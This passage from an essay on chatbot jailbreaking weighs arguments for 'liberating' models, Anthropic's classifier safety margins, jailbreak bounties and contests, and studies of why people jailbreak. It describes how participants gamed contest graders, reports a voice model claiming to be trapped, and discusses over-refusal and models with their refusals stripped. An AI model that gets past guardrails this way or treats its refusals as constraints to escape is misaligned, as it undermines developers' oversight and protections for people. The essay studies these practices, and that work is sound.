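The chemist's case suggests a way around this. Pliny says he got the information for the chemist, who therefore didn't need the technique. That limits the damage, but it also means Pliny decided the request was benign, after meeting the man on social media and without being sure where he worked. If Pliny is right about the chemist, Claude's classifier misjudged him, but a jailbreaker who makes the decision instead can misjudge the next person and has no better way to check.

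### Liberating the model

When Pliny talks about liberation, it is often unclear whether the aim is to free the model or its users. Pliny told TWiT that the real message to developers was "set him free", meaning the model, but gave as the reason that AI is becoming part of how people think. Pliny told Latent Space that humans and AI are heading for a symbiosis in which the freedom of one half will reflect that of the other. As a case for users' freedom, this adds little to the argument that adults may decide for themselves. The separate claim about the model's freedom is that guardrails wrong the model, or at least give a future sentient AI cause for resentment.

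Nobody has shown that current models have interests that a guardrail could harm. A model's statements are poor evidence of such interests. While Pliny was testing a voice model, the model began repeating that it was trapped and wanted Pliny to feel its pain. Pliny found this disturbing and described it to TWiT as an example of "AI psychosis", in which a user loses touch with reality.

Even if models do have interests, jailbreaking doesn't necessarily serve them. Developers train a model both to be helpful and to refuse certain things, and there is no obvious reason to regard the helpfulness as its true character and the refusals as constraints imposed on it. Jailbreaking manoeuvres the model into doing what it would otherwise decline to do, and few people would call that liberation if it were done to a person.

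Pliny could reply that the argument is a precaution, and that people should get into the habit of treating AI well even before they know whether it can suffer. That is a reasonable case for research into AI welfare, and perhaps for some restraint in how developers train models, but it is hard to see how it supports tricking a model into writing a drug recipe.

### Three requests

The six arguments are easier to compare when applied to particular requests. Suppose a chatbot refuses three people. One wants explicit fiction about invented adults, another an explanation of an already published software flaw, and the third instructions for a chemical weapon.

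| Argument | Explicit fiction about adults | Explanation of a known software flaw | Instructions for a chemical weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults may decide for themselves | Covers it | Covers learning about the flaw, but not using it on others | Does not cover it |
| Information should be free | Hardly applies, since the story reveals nothing | Covers it | Covers it only if the principle has no exceptions |
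| Attackers switch models | Hardly applies, since there is no attacker | Covers it in part | Casts doubt on the guardrail, but gives no reason to answer |
| Restrictions make models worse | Covers it, as far as creativity goes | Weak, for lack of evidence | Does not cover it |
| Guardrails block legitimate work | Covers it | Covers it | Covers a few specialists |
| The model should be liberated | Covers it | Covers it | Covers it |

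The request for erotic fiction has the strongest case for being answered. The characters are invented, so nobody is harmed without agreeing to it, and the writer loses something when the model refuses. A developer may still decline because some of its users are children, or because it doesn't want its product to write erotica, just as a publisher may turn down a manuscript. These are reasons to check ages or leave that market to other companies, but they have little to do with preventing serious harm. A writer who bypasses the rule for a private story therefore does little wrong, provided that the method doesn't also unlock dangerous answers for other people.

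The software flaw is a harder case because the request can move in small steps from explanation to attack code. An administrator needs to know what the flaw is, which systems it affects and how to tell whether someone has exploited it. Testing the repair may require code that triggers the flaw, and an attacker could use the same code against a company that hasn't installed the repair. According to Cisco Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, the central challenge for guardrails is to support such dual-use work without helping attackers. The arguments from free information and legitimate work clearly support explaining the flaw, but they support providing working attack code much less clearly. The freedom to take risks for oneself doesn't justify providing that code when the risk falls on whoever runs the unrepaired system.

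Honest people lose almost nothing when a chatbot withholds a recipe for the chemical weapon. The complaint about security theatre, that honest people bear a burden for no benefit, therefore barely applies here, even if attackers could get equally good instructions by switching models and the guardrail prevented nothing. Honest people lose something only when the guardrail also blocks the ordinary chemistry around the weapon, as happened to Pliny's chemist, and that is a reason to draw the line more precisely.

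A few people legitimately need dangerous material. Hunter mentions that police might use a modified model to simulate terrorist attacks. Such users are few enough for a developer or a government to vet, so their need doesn't justify a jailbreak prompt that anyone can use.

Only the argument for liberating the model applies equally to all three requests. If a guardrail wrongs the model, it does so whether it blocks a love scene or instructions for making a nerve agent. The argument is therefore little help in deciding which guardrails go too far.

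### Changing the rule, or changing the model

Someone who thinks a rule is wrong can ask the developer to change it. When this works, it helps everyone, including people who would never attempt a jailbreak, and the developer can relax one rule while keeping the rest. But it is slow, and the decision belongs to the developer. A novelist with a monthly subscription has hardly any influence, and Pliny says even well-known researchers struggle to get access to models without guardrails.

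BT6 has more influence because companies want its help. According to Pliny, the contract work never involves restricting a model's personality. The group looks for security holes, such as ones that could let an AI agent leak someone's credit card number, and recommends repairing the surrounding system before retraining the model. It also presses clients to publish the data from its tests. John V said in the Latent Space conversation that the group still accepts work if a company offers access to its newest technology and insists on secrecy, which makes it "open source up until we can't be", although the show notes present publication as a firm condition. But Pliny refused to continue with Anthropic's 2025 jailbreak challenge unless the company released the data, which it did not do.

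Pliny hopes that public jailbreaks will persuade developers to give up on guardrails, but people who post bypasses in protest against a rule may instead be helping developers enforce it. McCarthy writes in *AI Jailbreaking for Beginners* that AI companies rely on jailbreak prompts to train their models, and he describes his old forum as "free research" for them. Pliny has noticed some companies training on Pliny's prompts, after which their models became somewhat harder to jailbreak.

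The other alternative, which Hartford recommends, is an open-weight model without refusals. This has become much easier. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, lists over 6,000 from which people have removed the refusals by one recent method, up from about 600 in 2024, according to Michigan Public. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, says a laptop costing about $400 can run one. For a writer of explicit fiction, this is probably better than a jailbreak, because the story stays on the writer's own computer, no company can close the account, and the work doesn't require the most capable model. Such a model may also be good enough to explain a published software flaw, though it is less suited to finding new ones.

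But removing a model's refusals gives users access to even more than a jailbreak does, and it lasts. In *Guardrails Under Test*, a Combating Terrorism Center article, Hadley (2026) points out that the developer of a closed model can still update, restrict or withdraw it. Nobody can do this for a model on a private computer. Hadley also reports that a pilot benchmark by Tech Against Terrorism, which he directs, found almost no guardrails on altered open-weight models. Michigan Public describes a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research how much explosive it would take to destroy a building. Developers can reduce this danger by leaving some material out of a model's training, because a model can't reveal what it never learned. Early research suggests that doing so for biological weapons makes harmful answers less frequent.

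To address the breadth of the change, Hartford proposes what he calls composable alignment, in which users start with an unrestricted model and add the restrictions they want. A church, a newspaper and a horror writer could each have different rules. This would let people reject one guardrail without rejecting all of them, which jailbreaking seldom does. But it relies on users to restrict themselves, which the people who most need restrictions are the least likely to do.

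Weidmann defends unrestricted models by arguing that if only the powerful can use them, the present distribution of power will become permanent. The same worry applies when developers reserve some capabilities for verified customers. A self-taught researcher who was turned down would have to choose between a weaker open-weight model and a jailbreak.

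## What developers want from guardrails and from outside testers

A developer that turns away a self-taught researcher usually can't tell that the person is a researcher, because it sees only what people type. A consultant hired by a hospital to break into its network can send the same request as a criminal who plans to extort the hospital, and both can claim to have permission.

Checking users' intentions is harder than checking their nationality, which Anthropic had trouble doing in June 2026. That month, the US government restricted foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and to Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer guardrails, which Anthropic offers only to trusted partners. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

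Developers also argue that a few harms are so severe that even a rare success matters. Suppose one in 100,000 people who ask a particular question about a virus wants to start an outbreak, and a good answer would make the attempt much more likely to succeed. Refusing everyone inconveniences 99,999 people to stop one, and most of them would probably accept that if they knew the odds. But this reasoning works only if the attacker couldn't get the same help from a textbook. Few subjects involve harm on this scale, so the argument doesn't justify refusing explicit fiction or a rude joke.

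Developers don't expect their guardrails to stop everyone. Anthropic thinks it is "probably impossible" to make a model that resists every jailbreak. Its paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) notes that people had described this kind of attack more than ten years earlier, and that Anthropic's researchers still knew of no deep-learning model in use that fully resisted it. Anthropic therefore aims to make jailbreaks hard to find, and to find the serious ones before criminals do.

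Only the first person to find a jailbreak has to do that work, because others can copy it from a forum the next day. A developer that relies on jailbreaks being hard to find therefore needs the finders to keep them secret, and many of the terms that developers set for outside testers follow from this.

### How the safety margin works

Anthropic explained its safety margin in two posts about Fable 5, published in June and July 2026. Both posts concern the cybersecurity classifiers, though a developer could use the same method for any subject.

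Requests about computer security range from plainly harmless to plainly harmful. Fixing a typo in a program is harmless, looking for flaws in a piece of software is ambiguous, and combining several flaws into a working attack is harmful. Anthropic wants to block the harmful requests and most of the ambiguous ones, so its classifier needs a cutoff somewhere in that range.

The classifier misjudges some requests. If Anthropic set the threshold exactly where requests become ambiguous, some dangerous ones would look slightly safer than they were and get through. It therefore sets the threshold among requests that look harmless. The range between these two thresholds is the safety margin, and a request has to look very clearly safe to avoid it. Anthropic expected Fable 5's wide margin to frustrate users, but accepted this so that it could offer the model's other abilities widely.

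The margin also limits the harm from some jailbreaks. A prompt that gets slightly past the classifier may unlock only something inside the margin, which was probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak. A narrow harmful jailbreak gets past the margin but unlocks only one dangerous behaviour. Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks. At the end of June, it regarded every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 as minor.

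The picture of a line understates the risk a little, because it makes jailbreaks look like small pushes along it. A request for malware disguised as routine debugging may cross the whole margin in one step. A wide margin also gives people more restrictions to bypass. The government's order in June followed a report that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws. If Anthropic is right, they had unlocked only routine defensive work that it was blocking out of caution. Anthropic then effectively widened the margin by training a new classifier, which stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding and debugging.

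### Four classes of cybersecurity request

In its July post, Anthropic sorted cybersecurity requests into four classes and described how it intends Fable 5's classifiers to treat them.

| Class | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding from antivirus software | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing attack code, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block it until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
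| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing security updates, analysing logs, studying how malware works, teaching | Allow it, apart from false positives |

Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly use some of the techniques it prohibits. For instance, they may try to get past their own company's antivirus software to test it. Anthropic still blocks requests for help with these techniques because it thinks they help attackers far more than defenders, and because they are common in real attacks.

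The hospital consultant's work falls into the high-risk dual use class. Anthropic accepts that professionals do such work every day and that the only difference between them and criminals is who is doing it and with whose authority. The classifier doesn't have that information, so it blocks both. The class also includes bug bounty work, so a researcher is not supposed to be able to use Fable 5 to attack another company's software, even when that company is offering a reward.

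Anthropic wants to block Fable 5 from finding software flaws that other widely available models would miss, but let it find the rest so that defenders can repair them. If a rival releases a better model, some of the blocked work should therefore become acceptable. This is sensible, because continuing to block it would hamper defenders and hardly slow attackers. Anthropic also concedes part of the critics' argument that attackers simply switch models.

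The rule is hard to apply, though. A classifier that screens requests to check code can't measure how well hidden the flaws are before the model has looked for them. It can screen the finished answer instead, but then it has to estimate how hard the flaws were to find, which takes expert judgment.

Other rule-breaking falls outside these classes. Anthropic leaves fraud, cheating in video games and automated CAPTCHA solving to other classifiers, or doesn't block them at all. It also doesn't try to stop people from extracting Claude's system prompt, though some hobbyists count that as a success.

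### Pressure to block and pressure to answer

Developers block requests to protect themselves as well as for safety. If a model helps someone commit a crime, its developer may have to answer to courts, regulators and reporters. Someone the model wrongly refuses will usually just complain. Even if the two mistakes did equal harm overall, the developer would have more to fear from helping with a crime.

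A government order forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 offline three days after its release. Anthropic could not offer the model again until 1 July, after what Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called "a fragile truce". According to a news report that Willison quoted while the model was offline, one way for Anthropic to end the standoff was to make models that nobody can jailbreak, though this may be impossible. A developer facing such a demand can come close to meeting it only by making the model refuse far more requests or by withdrawing it.

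Customers give developers a reason to limit guardrails. The first version of Anthropic's classifiers withstood two months of attacks, but it refused so many harmless questions and needed so much computing power that the company doubted it was practical to use. Anthropic nearly eliminated the extra refusals in the next version, by its own measurements, but that version still added about 24% to the cost of computing each answer.

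Anthropic also softens the refusals. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. The user still gets an answer, so Anthropic is less likely to lose the customer.

Complaints about restrictions don't show that people leave because of them. Fortune (2026) quoted a critic of Fable 5's limits who argued that concentrating such capabilities slows scientific progress. It also quoted Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, who found the model considerably better than nearly every other public model he had used. Customers will probably tolerate more refusals from the best model than from a mediocre one, because they lose more by switching. Some business customers even want strict guardrails. A bank, for example, doesn't want its customer service chatbot to write poems about the manager.

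Competition makes it harder to balance these pressures. A developer that blocks more than its rivals may lose customers to them without making the blocked material any harder to get. Anthropic calls for strong regulation that applies equally to all developers of the most advanced models. Such rules could make everyone safer, and would also keep Anthropic's caution from putting it at a disadvantage.

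### The first bounties

According to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024), no technology company had a formal process in August 2024 for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in a chatbot's output. That month, Anthropic announced a reward of up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks that got past a guardrail it had not yet released.

In the trial of the early classifiers, participants had to use a single technique to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. Anthropic estimated that 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks*, most exploited the grading instead of only trying to defeat the guardrails. They got the model to write long or indirect answers that scored well but did not necessarily contain what a criminal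 would need. Anthropic's researchers remarked that attackers target a system's weakest component, which here was the grading. Paid testers have good reason to exploit the grading, because it determines whether they get paid.

Willison was disappointed that only a universal jailbreak counted, because he thought a technique that unlocked some of the ten answers would also have revealed worrying gaps. Such a technique could be enough for a criminal who needs only one answer. Anthropic later reasoned that serious harm often requires several steps, and that a broad technique is more likely to cover all of them. That is a reason to pay most for universal jailbreaks, but it doesn't justify paying nothing for partial ones. A tester who finds a partial jailbreak has little reason to report it, and may keep it in the hope of developing it into a winning entry.

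### The public challenge of February 2025

On 3 February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack an improved version of the classifiers for a week. Participants had to pass eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic offered no prize at first, but two days later it promised $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels, and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

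Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 exchanges with the model and about 3,700 hours of work. All 339 had passed the first level, so the count may leave out people who tried and failed there. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. Tagliabue, the red teamer with a background in psychology, was the first. A team of two, Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, passed with a jailbreak that Anthropic accepted as universal, and a third entrant came close to that standard.

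Anthropic rewarded all four successful entrants, paying $55,000 in total, $25,000 more than it had promised. That comes to about $15 an hour over 3,700 hours of work, but the other entrants received nothing. In *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, Dane Sherrets of HackerOne says Anthropic gained a mindset distinct from that of people who build models.

The challenge showed that a universal jailbreak existed and that a crowd needed most of a week to find it. How long a criminal would need is harder to estimate. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a criminal would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in ordinary use it could investigate accounts that kept triggering them and fix any weakness it found. These conditions made the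 contest easier than a real attack, but a criminal might need fewer than eight answers.

Pliny the Prompter also took part at first. According to Pliny's account on Latent Space, Pliny had passed about four levels with an adapted old prompt when the website failed to show a new question. Pliny said the grader then accepted the previous answer each time Pliny resubmitted it, until the end. VentureBeat reported that other participants had advanced because of the same fault. Anthropic fixed it and announced that its servers showed no winner, and Pliny had to restart from the first level.

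Pliny then asked what participants would get out of it, and whether Anthropic would publish the data it was "farming from the community for free". Anthropic offered cash but didn't release the data, so Pliny didn't take part. Pliny reasoned that companies have too few researchers to explore a model's behaviour on their own, and that the people who do it for them should at least be able to see the results, though publication could be delayed.

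Pliny also said that the grader often gave wrong verdicts in both directions. Anthropic found that the grader had refused to mark about 1% of submissions, and 10% on one question, and that running it again would have changed 0.26% of all outcomes. This doesn't fully answer the complaint, because a second run exposes inconsistent verdicts but may miss mistakes that the grader makes every time.

### Private bounties and public ones

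Since the challenge, Anthropic and OpenAI have both moved most of their paid jailbreaking into private programmes and raised the rewards. In *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), Anthropic offered invited researchers up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of another set of unreleased classifiers. It also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks found on social media and in forums. By March 2026 it had a permanent programme that paid up to $35,000 for universal jailbreaks that extract detailed information about biological threats.

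OpenAI's bounties developed in a similar way. In July 2025 it opened its first bounty on biological risk, which covered only ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks for its user (OpenAI, *Agent bio bug bounty*, 2025). That September, researchers testing GPT-5 had to get the model to answer ten questions from a fresh conversation without setting off the company's monitoring. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for doing this with one prompt and $10,000 with several, with smaller awards possible. So OpenAI has at least partly answered Willison's objection. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and doubled the top reward to $50,000.

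After Anthropic's challenge, The Decoder (2025) suggested that universal jailbreaks would become more valuable as models improved, and that language models might develop their own security trade, as operating systems have. Rewards have since risen, in line with that suggestion. This may be because universal jailbreaks have become harder to find or because developers fear them more, but we can't tell which from the amounts alone.

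Researchers must accept significant conditions to receive this money. OpenAI requires them to sign a non-disclosure agreement, which for GPT-5 covered every prompt, answer and finding. Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), participants get free access to a test version of the company's latest model and classifiers. They may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they may not publish a jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it. Anthropic may use and publish their data indefinitely.

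Anthropic treats ordinary software flaws differently. In the May 2026 rules for its separate security bounty, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish what they find and asks only to coordinate the timing. This is probably because attackers can adapt a blocked jailbreak more easily than a repaired software flaw. But secrecy about jailbreaks prevents outsiders from checking whether a repair worked or learning how often Anthropic has paid for a universal jailbreak.

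In July 2026, Anthropic opened another programme on HackerOne, for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. The company gave no reward amounts in its two announcement posts, but promised that a team would monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. Security specialist Chema Alonso, writing in El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework*, welcomed the programme as a big change in how seriously the industry takes jailbreaks, and contrasted it with OpenAI's ChatGPT bounty, which still excluded jailbreaks.

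In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty that excludes general jailbreaks. Its examples include jailbreaks that produce rude language or information that is easy to find with a search engine. The programme pays for reports of other kinds of misuse, including prompt injections that take over a user's AI agent, leaks of the company's secrets and ways of evading account bans. A prompt injection has to work at least half the time to qualify.

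OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to harm, provided that it can take "discrete remediation steps". Most jailbreaks don't meet that condition because no single fix stops them. OpenAI pays publicly for problems it can fix one at a time, but it also runs private programmes on biology that pay selected people for the jailbreaks it fears most. The exclusion therefore doesn't mean that OpenAI considers all jailbreaks harmless.

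Still, someone who bypasses a guardrail to get a dirty song could fairly read the list of exclusions as support. If OpenAI doesn't think rude answers are worth a bounty report, it presumably doesn't think they do much damage. It may keep the guardrail for other reasons, such as its reputation or its younger users.

### Contests that publish their results

Independent organisers can set different terms. HackAPrompt 2.0, which Learn Prompting opened in 2025 with sponsorship from OpenAI, combined prize money with some openness. Publicity for the contest has put its prizes at $500,000, but Learn Prompting promised a little over $100,000 in its launch notice, *NEW: HackAPrompt 2.0 x OpenAI*, with $50,000 for a track on chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons and $60,000 for one on agents and other subjects. The larger figure may include tracks planned separately.

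Entrants can gain better job prospects as well as prize money. Learn Prompting claims that half the winners of the first contest had no experience in AI or security. One of them, who had studied psychology and biology, won over $28,000 and then became a red teamer working with Anthropic. An employer learns more from a successful entry than from a degree, and someone without credentials may value that proof of skill more than the prize.

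Pliny agreed to a HackAPrompt track on the condition that the organisers publish the track's data, and they did. Anthropic had refused the same condition a few months earlier. The difference partly reflects bargaining power, because Pliny is famous enough to bring entrants to a contest.

Participants often accept very little pay. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge* (2025) reports that 224 teams made 370,724 attempts while competing for $10,000, less than three cents per attempt. Microsoft rewarded originality with bonuses for solving levels that few other teams had solved, and promised to analyse the submissions in detail.

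Researchers may withhold attack data to keep a test useful, as well as to prevent misuse. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), researchers turned entries from a public red-teaming contest into a test of 4,700 attacks and tried it on 19 models. Most of the AI agents broke their rules on nearly every kind of task within 10 to 100 attempts. The researchers said they would keep the test private and update it through further contests. If they published the attacks, a developer could train a model to resist exactly those, and a good score would then say little about how well the model resists new ones.

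Participants shared their findings more openly in the contest on gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. ndurner, who took part, reports in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* that it drew more than 600 submissions and that fifteen teams presented their work afterwards. ndurner presented several ways past the model's guardrails and put the slides online. OpenAI risked less here than it would with ChatGPT, because users of gpt-oss can remove its refusals anyway.

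### Which conflicts better terms could settle

The four main groups differ in what they want from a jailbreak and in how much control they have over the findings.

| Group | What counts as success | What is rewarded | Who owns or controls the data | When findings become public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Serious attacks become costly, and customers stay | Sales, a good reputation, peace with regulators | The developer, for tests on its own service | When the developer chooses, often only as a summary |
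| Paid testers | An answer that satisfies the client or the grader | Money, further invitations, a job | Usually the developer or the contest's organiser | With permission, if ever |
| Hobbyists | A bypass that works, ideally before anyone else's | Recognition, fun, the blocked answer itself | The hobbyist has the prompt, and the developer usually has a record of the conversation | Often at once |
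| Academics | A result that others can check | Publications and citations | Usually the researchers, within the developer's terms | With the paper, sometimes after a warning to the developer |

These incentives lead to many disputes over when to publish, which can arise even between people who agree completely about which requests a model should refuse. A hobbyist who waits three months may see someone else post the same trick and get the credit. An academic who can't show the data may not get the paper accepted. The developer bears the risk if a published technique leads to an attack, and it gains little when competitors learn from its tests.

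Better terms could settle part of that dispute. Pliny accepts a delay, and Anthropic already lets researchers publish software flaws after coordinating with the company. A developer could promise to release contest data after a year, with the most dangerous answers removed, or to publish how many universal jailbreaks it has paid for. It could also pay for partial jailbreaks on a fixed scale rather than at its discretion, which would give testers less reason to withhold them.

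The Anthropic and OpenAI bounties also reward only people who get a guardrail to let something harmful through. Neither company offers a reward in these programmes for showing that a guardrail blocks a thousand harmless questions from nurses. Anthropic invites comments on its cybersecurity guardrails by email, but unpaid feedback attracts less effort than a $35,000 bounty. If a developer fixes every reported jailbreak with a broader classifier, and nobody is paid to report the harmless requests it then blocks, refusals will tend to increase even if nobody wants them to. A bounty for false positives would be easy to try, since harmless questions are safe to publish.

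Even if Anthropic published all its data and paid every participant, Pliny would still object to a company deciding what adults may ask its chatbot. A better contract would not settle how many harmless requests a developer may refuse in order to stop one harmful one, either. Two people with the same evidence can disagree about that because one cares more about a small chance of disaster and the other more about the daily burden on everyone else. Developers have a commercial interest in some of their answers, but a nonprofit running the same model would face the same choice.

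The hospital's consultant has a different problem. Anthropic agrees that the work is legitimate and would presumably like to be paid for helping with it, but it doesn't know who the consultant is. Proof of identity and a copy of the hospital's contract might be enough to settle the matter.

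## What is known about jailbreakers' motives

Most people who jailbreak a model have no contract or other record that shows why they did it, so researchers have to ask them or infer their motives from what they post. Researchers who interviewed jailbreakers met mostly curious, well-meaning people, while those who collected prompts from forums wrote about "adversaries". Much of this difference comes from where the researchers looked, and some from how they defined the people they were studying.

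### What enthusiasts said in the first weeks

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people by video call in December 2022 and January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT's release. They began with the people most active in showing jailbreaks on Twitter, Discord and Slack, then asked each interviewee to suggest others. The group included professors, software engineers, a penetration tester, a game designer, an artist and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. Nearly all were men. The researchers approached twelve people who were not men, and four agreed to talk.

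The interviewers explained their aims only at the end and let people describe the activity in their own terms. It had no common name yet. Six interviewees called it prompt engineering, four called it red teaming and two called it jailbreaking, while others preferred "alchemy" or "spellcasting".

Inie and colleagues chose "LLM red teaming" (LLM stands for large language model) and defined it by five characteristics:

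- It seeks limits: people try to get from a model what its creators did not want it to give.
- It is non-malicious.
- It is manual, in that people write the prompts themselves instead of having a program generate them.
- It is a team effort, because people borrow and adapt one another's prompts even if they have never met.
- It takes an "alchemist mindset": people mix ingredients to see what happens, without knowing why a mixture works.

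Inie and colleagues describe red teaming as non-malicious partly because none of their interviewees expressed any wish to do harm, and partly because they define it that way. Someone who found jailbreaks and kept them for a crime would fall outside their subject. They also acknowledge that people were unlikely to tell them about anything illegal, so the study can't show that jailbreakers in general mean well.

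Most interviewees jailbroke models in their own time and for its own sake. Many were curious about what the models could do, and one described a "trance state of trial and error" in which he spent an hour or two on a question he hadn't meant to pursue. Another was trying to work out how the technology would affect him. Some treated the models as a new medium for art.

Most interviewees jailbroke models for fun. One said, "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" Another failed to get a fight scene between Tolkien's Tom Bombadil and the Marvel character Drax, had the model write them discussing their feelings in the woods instead, and found the result much more entertaining. People also made games of it, trying to get a model to write a methamphetamine recipe, instructions for raising the dead or a plan to turn the world into paper clips. One interviewee set challenges like these for friends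 and family.

Many (in this study, between seven and 13 people) also worried about what might happen if nobody tested the models openly. One wanted to dispel any idea that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had powerful AI under control: "when faced with a clever opponent, these things will break down immediately". The same man did not think it mattered whether an AI says racist things, but he cared whether developers can stop their models from doing whatever they try to prevent. Someone with this view can consider a rule unimportant and still see its failure as a serious warning.

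Interviewees also mentioned money and reputation. Some worked on company red teams, and one who did not said, "I want somebody to hire me to do this." When asked about other outside rewards, many mentioned attention online. One had asked ChatGPT to rewrite the song "Baby Got Back" in the style of the *Canterbury Tales*, and about 100,000 people saw the result.

Pliny gives objecting to the restrictions as a main reason for jailbreaking, but it is not among the motives in the study. The subject apparently did come up, since the researchers labelled some passages "censorship" and "unwanted safety", but they left both labels in an uncategorised group. One interviewee complained that models made safer could develop an "incurable LinkedIn brain condition", meaning prose so bland it seems unnatural. Inie and colleagues present this as a side effect of successful red teaming, whereas Pliny would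 see it as a reason to jailbreak.

Some interviewees also managed how they appeared. One spoke of subjugating the models and later asked the researchers not to put his name on the remark, so they withheld even his participant number. Someone that careful about a passing comment is very unlikely to have volunteered that he planned to commit fraud.

The study has other limits as a guide to how common each motive is. Inie and colleagues deliberately give mostly vague quantities such as "many", because they wanted to map the range of motives and thought rare ones deserved as much attention as common ones. One interviewee joined the team and helped analyse the interviews. Most of the interviews also took place before prompts such as DAN had spread beyond a few enthusiasts.

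### Why researchers collect attacks

Jailbreaking has since become an academic subject, and people take it up for different reasons. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or reuse red-teaming datasets, collections of prompts for provoking harmful answers. They found 107 suitable people through two websites where researchers share data and code, ranked them by how widely others used their work, and invited 76. Fifteen of those who accepted were PhD students, and one was still in high school. Only three of the 16 people invited from industry agreed.

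Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found four motives among their interviewees. Several became interested by watching strangers jailbreak models. One had seen Reddit users share ChatGPT's detailed answers about robbery, and another had found an online community where anonymous users discussed how to "tame" a humanlike chatbot. Others wanted to solve a technical problem that suited their training. Some began because of institutions. One tested whether models met the requirements of the European Union's AI Act, and another entered a red-teaming competition that grew into larger projects. Several were most interested in what to do after an attack, and wanted ways to repair many weaknesses at once.

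These researchers and the early enthusiasts don't always value the same work. One machine learning specialist said that rewriting prompts, which hobbyists enjoy, contributes little to the technology. None of the four motives is career advancement, although most interviewees were students who presumably needed publications. That may be because the interviewers asked about published work, and people naturally explain why they did such work by talking about its subject. The sample also leaves out datasets on security exploits and code generation, so it offers little evidence about people who jailbreak models to hack.

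### How little motive it takes

In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) show how easily people without any particular motive could jailbreak a model. They recruited 92 people through social media and word of mouth, nearly two thirds of them aged 18 to 25, and asked them all to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story. Half rated their knowledge of jailbreaking at five or less out of ten. In each half, 23 of the 46 people could use ChatGPT to help write their prompts. Everyone received a $15 gift card and could try as often as they liked or stop at any time.

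Of the 46 novices, 39 began by asking for the story directly, and the model refused each time. Many then got past the guardrails, although the self-described experts got detailed answers more often. Help from ChatGPT made no statistically significant difference.

The researchers chose the task and paid participants to attempt it, so the results don't explain why people jailbreak models voluntarily. They do suggest that a successful jailbreak was weak evidence of expertise or determination, at least with GPT-3.5. If a novice could do it for a gift card, mild annoyance at a refusal could have been enough motivation. The newest closed models are harder to jailbreak, so the people who succeed against them are probably more committed.

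Yu and colleagues also invited comments after participants had tried to jailbreak a model. A third were astonished that a seemingly secure model could behave this way, and 53 of the 92 thought stronger security and regulation were urgently needed. People who jailbreak models without being asked might answer differently, since those who dislike guardrails have more reason to do it.

### What people post

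Shen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts from three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three websites and two public datasets. They identified 1,405 of these, about 9%, as jailbreaks, mostly by relying on users' own labels, such as "Jailbreak" or "Bypass". The largest single source of jailbreaks was FlowGPT, a website for sharing prompts of all kinds, with 405. Earlier in 2023, most new jailbreaks came from Reddit and Discord, but from September on, websites supplied about three quarters or more.

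Many accounts posted only once, which the researchers interpret as a sign that most posters were amateurs. But 28 accounts kept refining and sharing jailbreaks for more than 100 days, averaging nine prompts each. The busiest shared 36 across three Discord servers in 250 days and soon adapted its prompts to newer models. Such persistence suggests a hobby or a business, but the counts aren't enough to tell which.

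Two figures in the study don't show why people jailbreak models. The 131 "jailbreak communities" are groups of similarly worded prompts that a program sorted, not groups of people. The researchers tested the jailbreaks on 13 kinds of prohibited request from OpenAI's usage policy. GPT-4 wrote the questions, so the people who posted the jailbreaks may never have wanted answers to any of them.

The wording of the prompts suggests what some posters wanted. Two of the larger clusters appeared only on FlowGPT, from late May and mid-August 2023. The most characteristic words include "explicit" in one cluster and "rpg" (role-playing game) and "player" in the other. When a researcher added a question about political campaign emails after a prompt from one of these clusters, ChatGPT declined to help because "My sole purpose is satisfying men's desires". Prompts in another cluster required profanity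 in every sentence. Some people evidently wanted sexual content, games or swearing, although keywords can't show how many.

Shen and colleagues mapped the prompts by meaning and found that most jailbreaks lay close to ordinary requests for games and stories, because role-play is also a common way to get past a guardrail. Someone who asks for a story may therefore want the story or may be using it to disguise something else.

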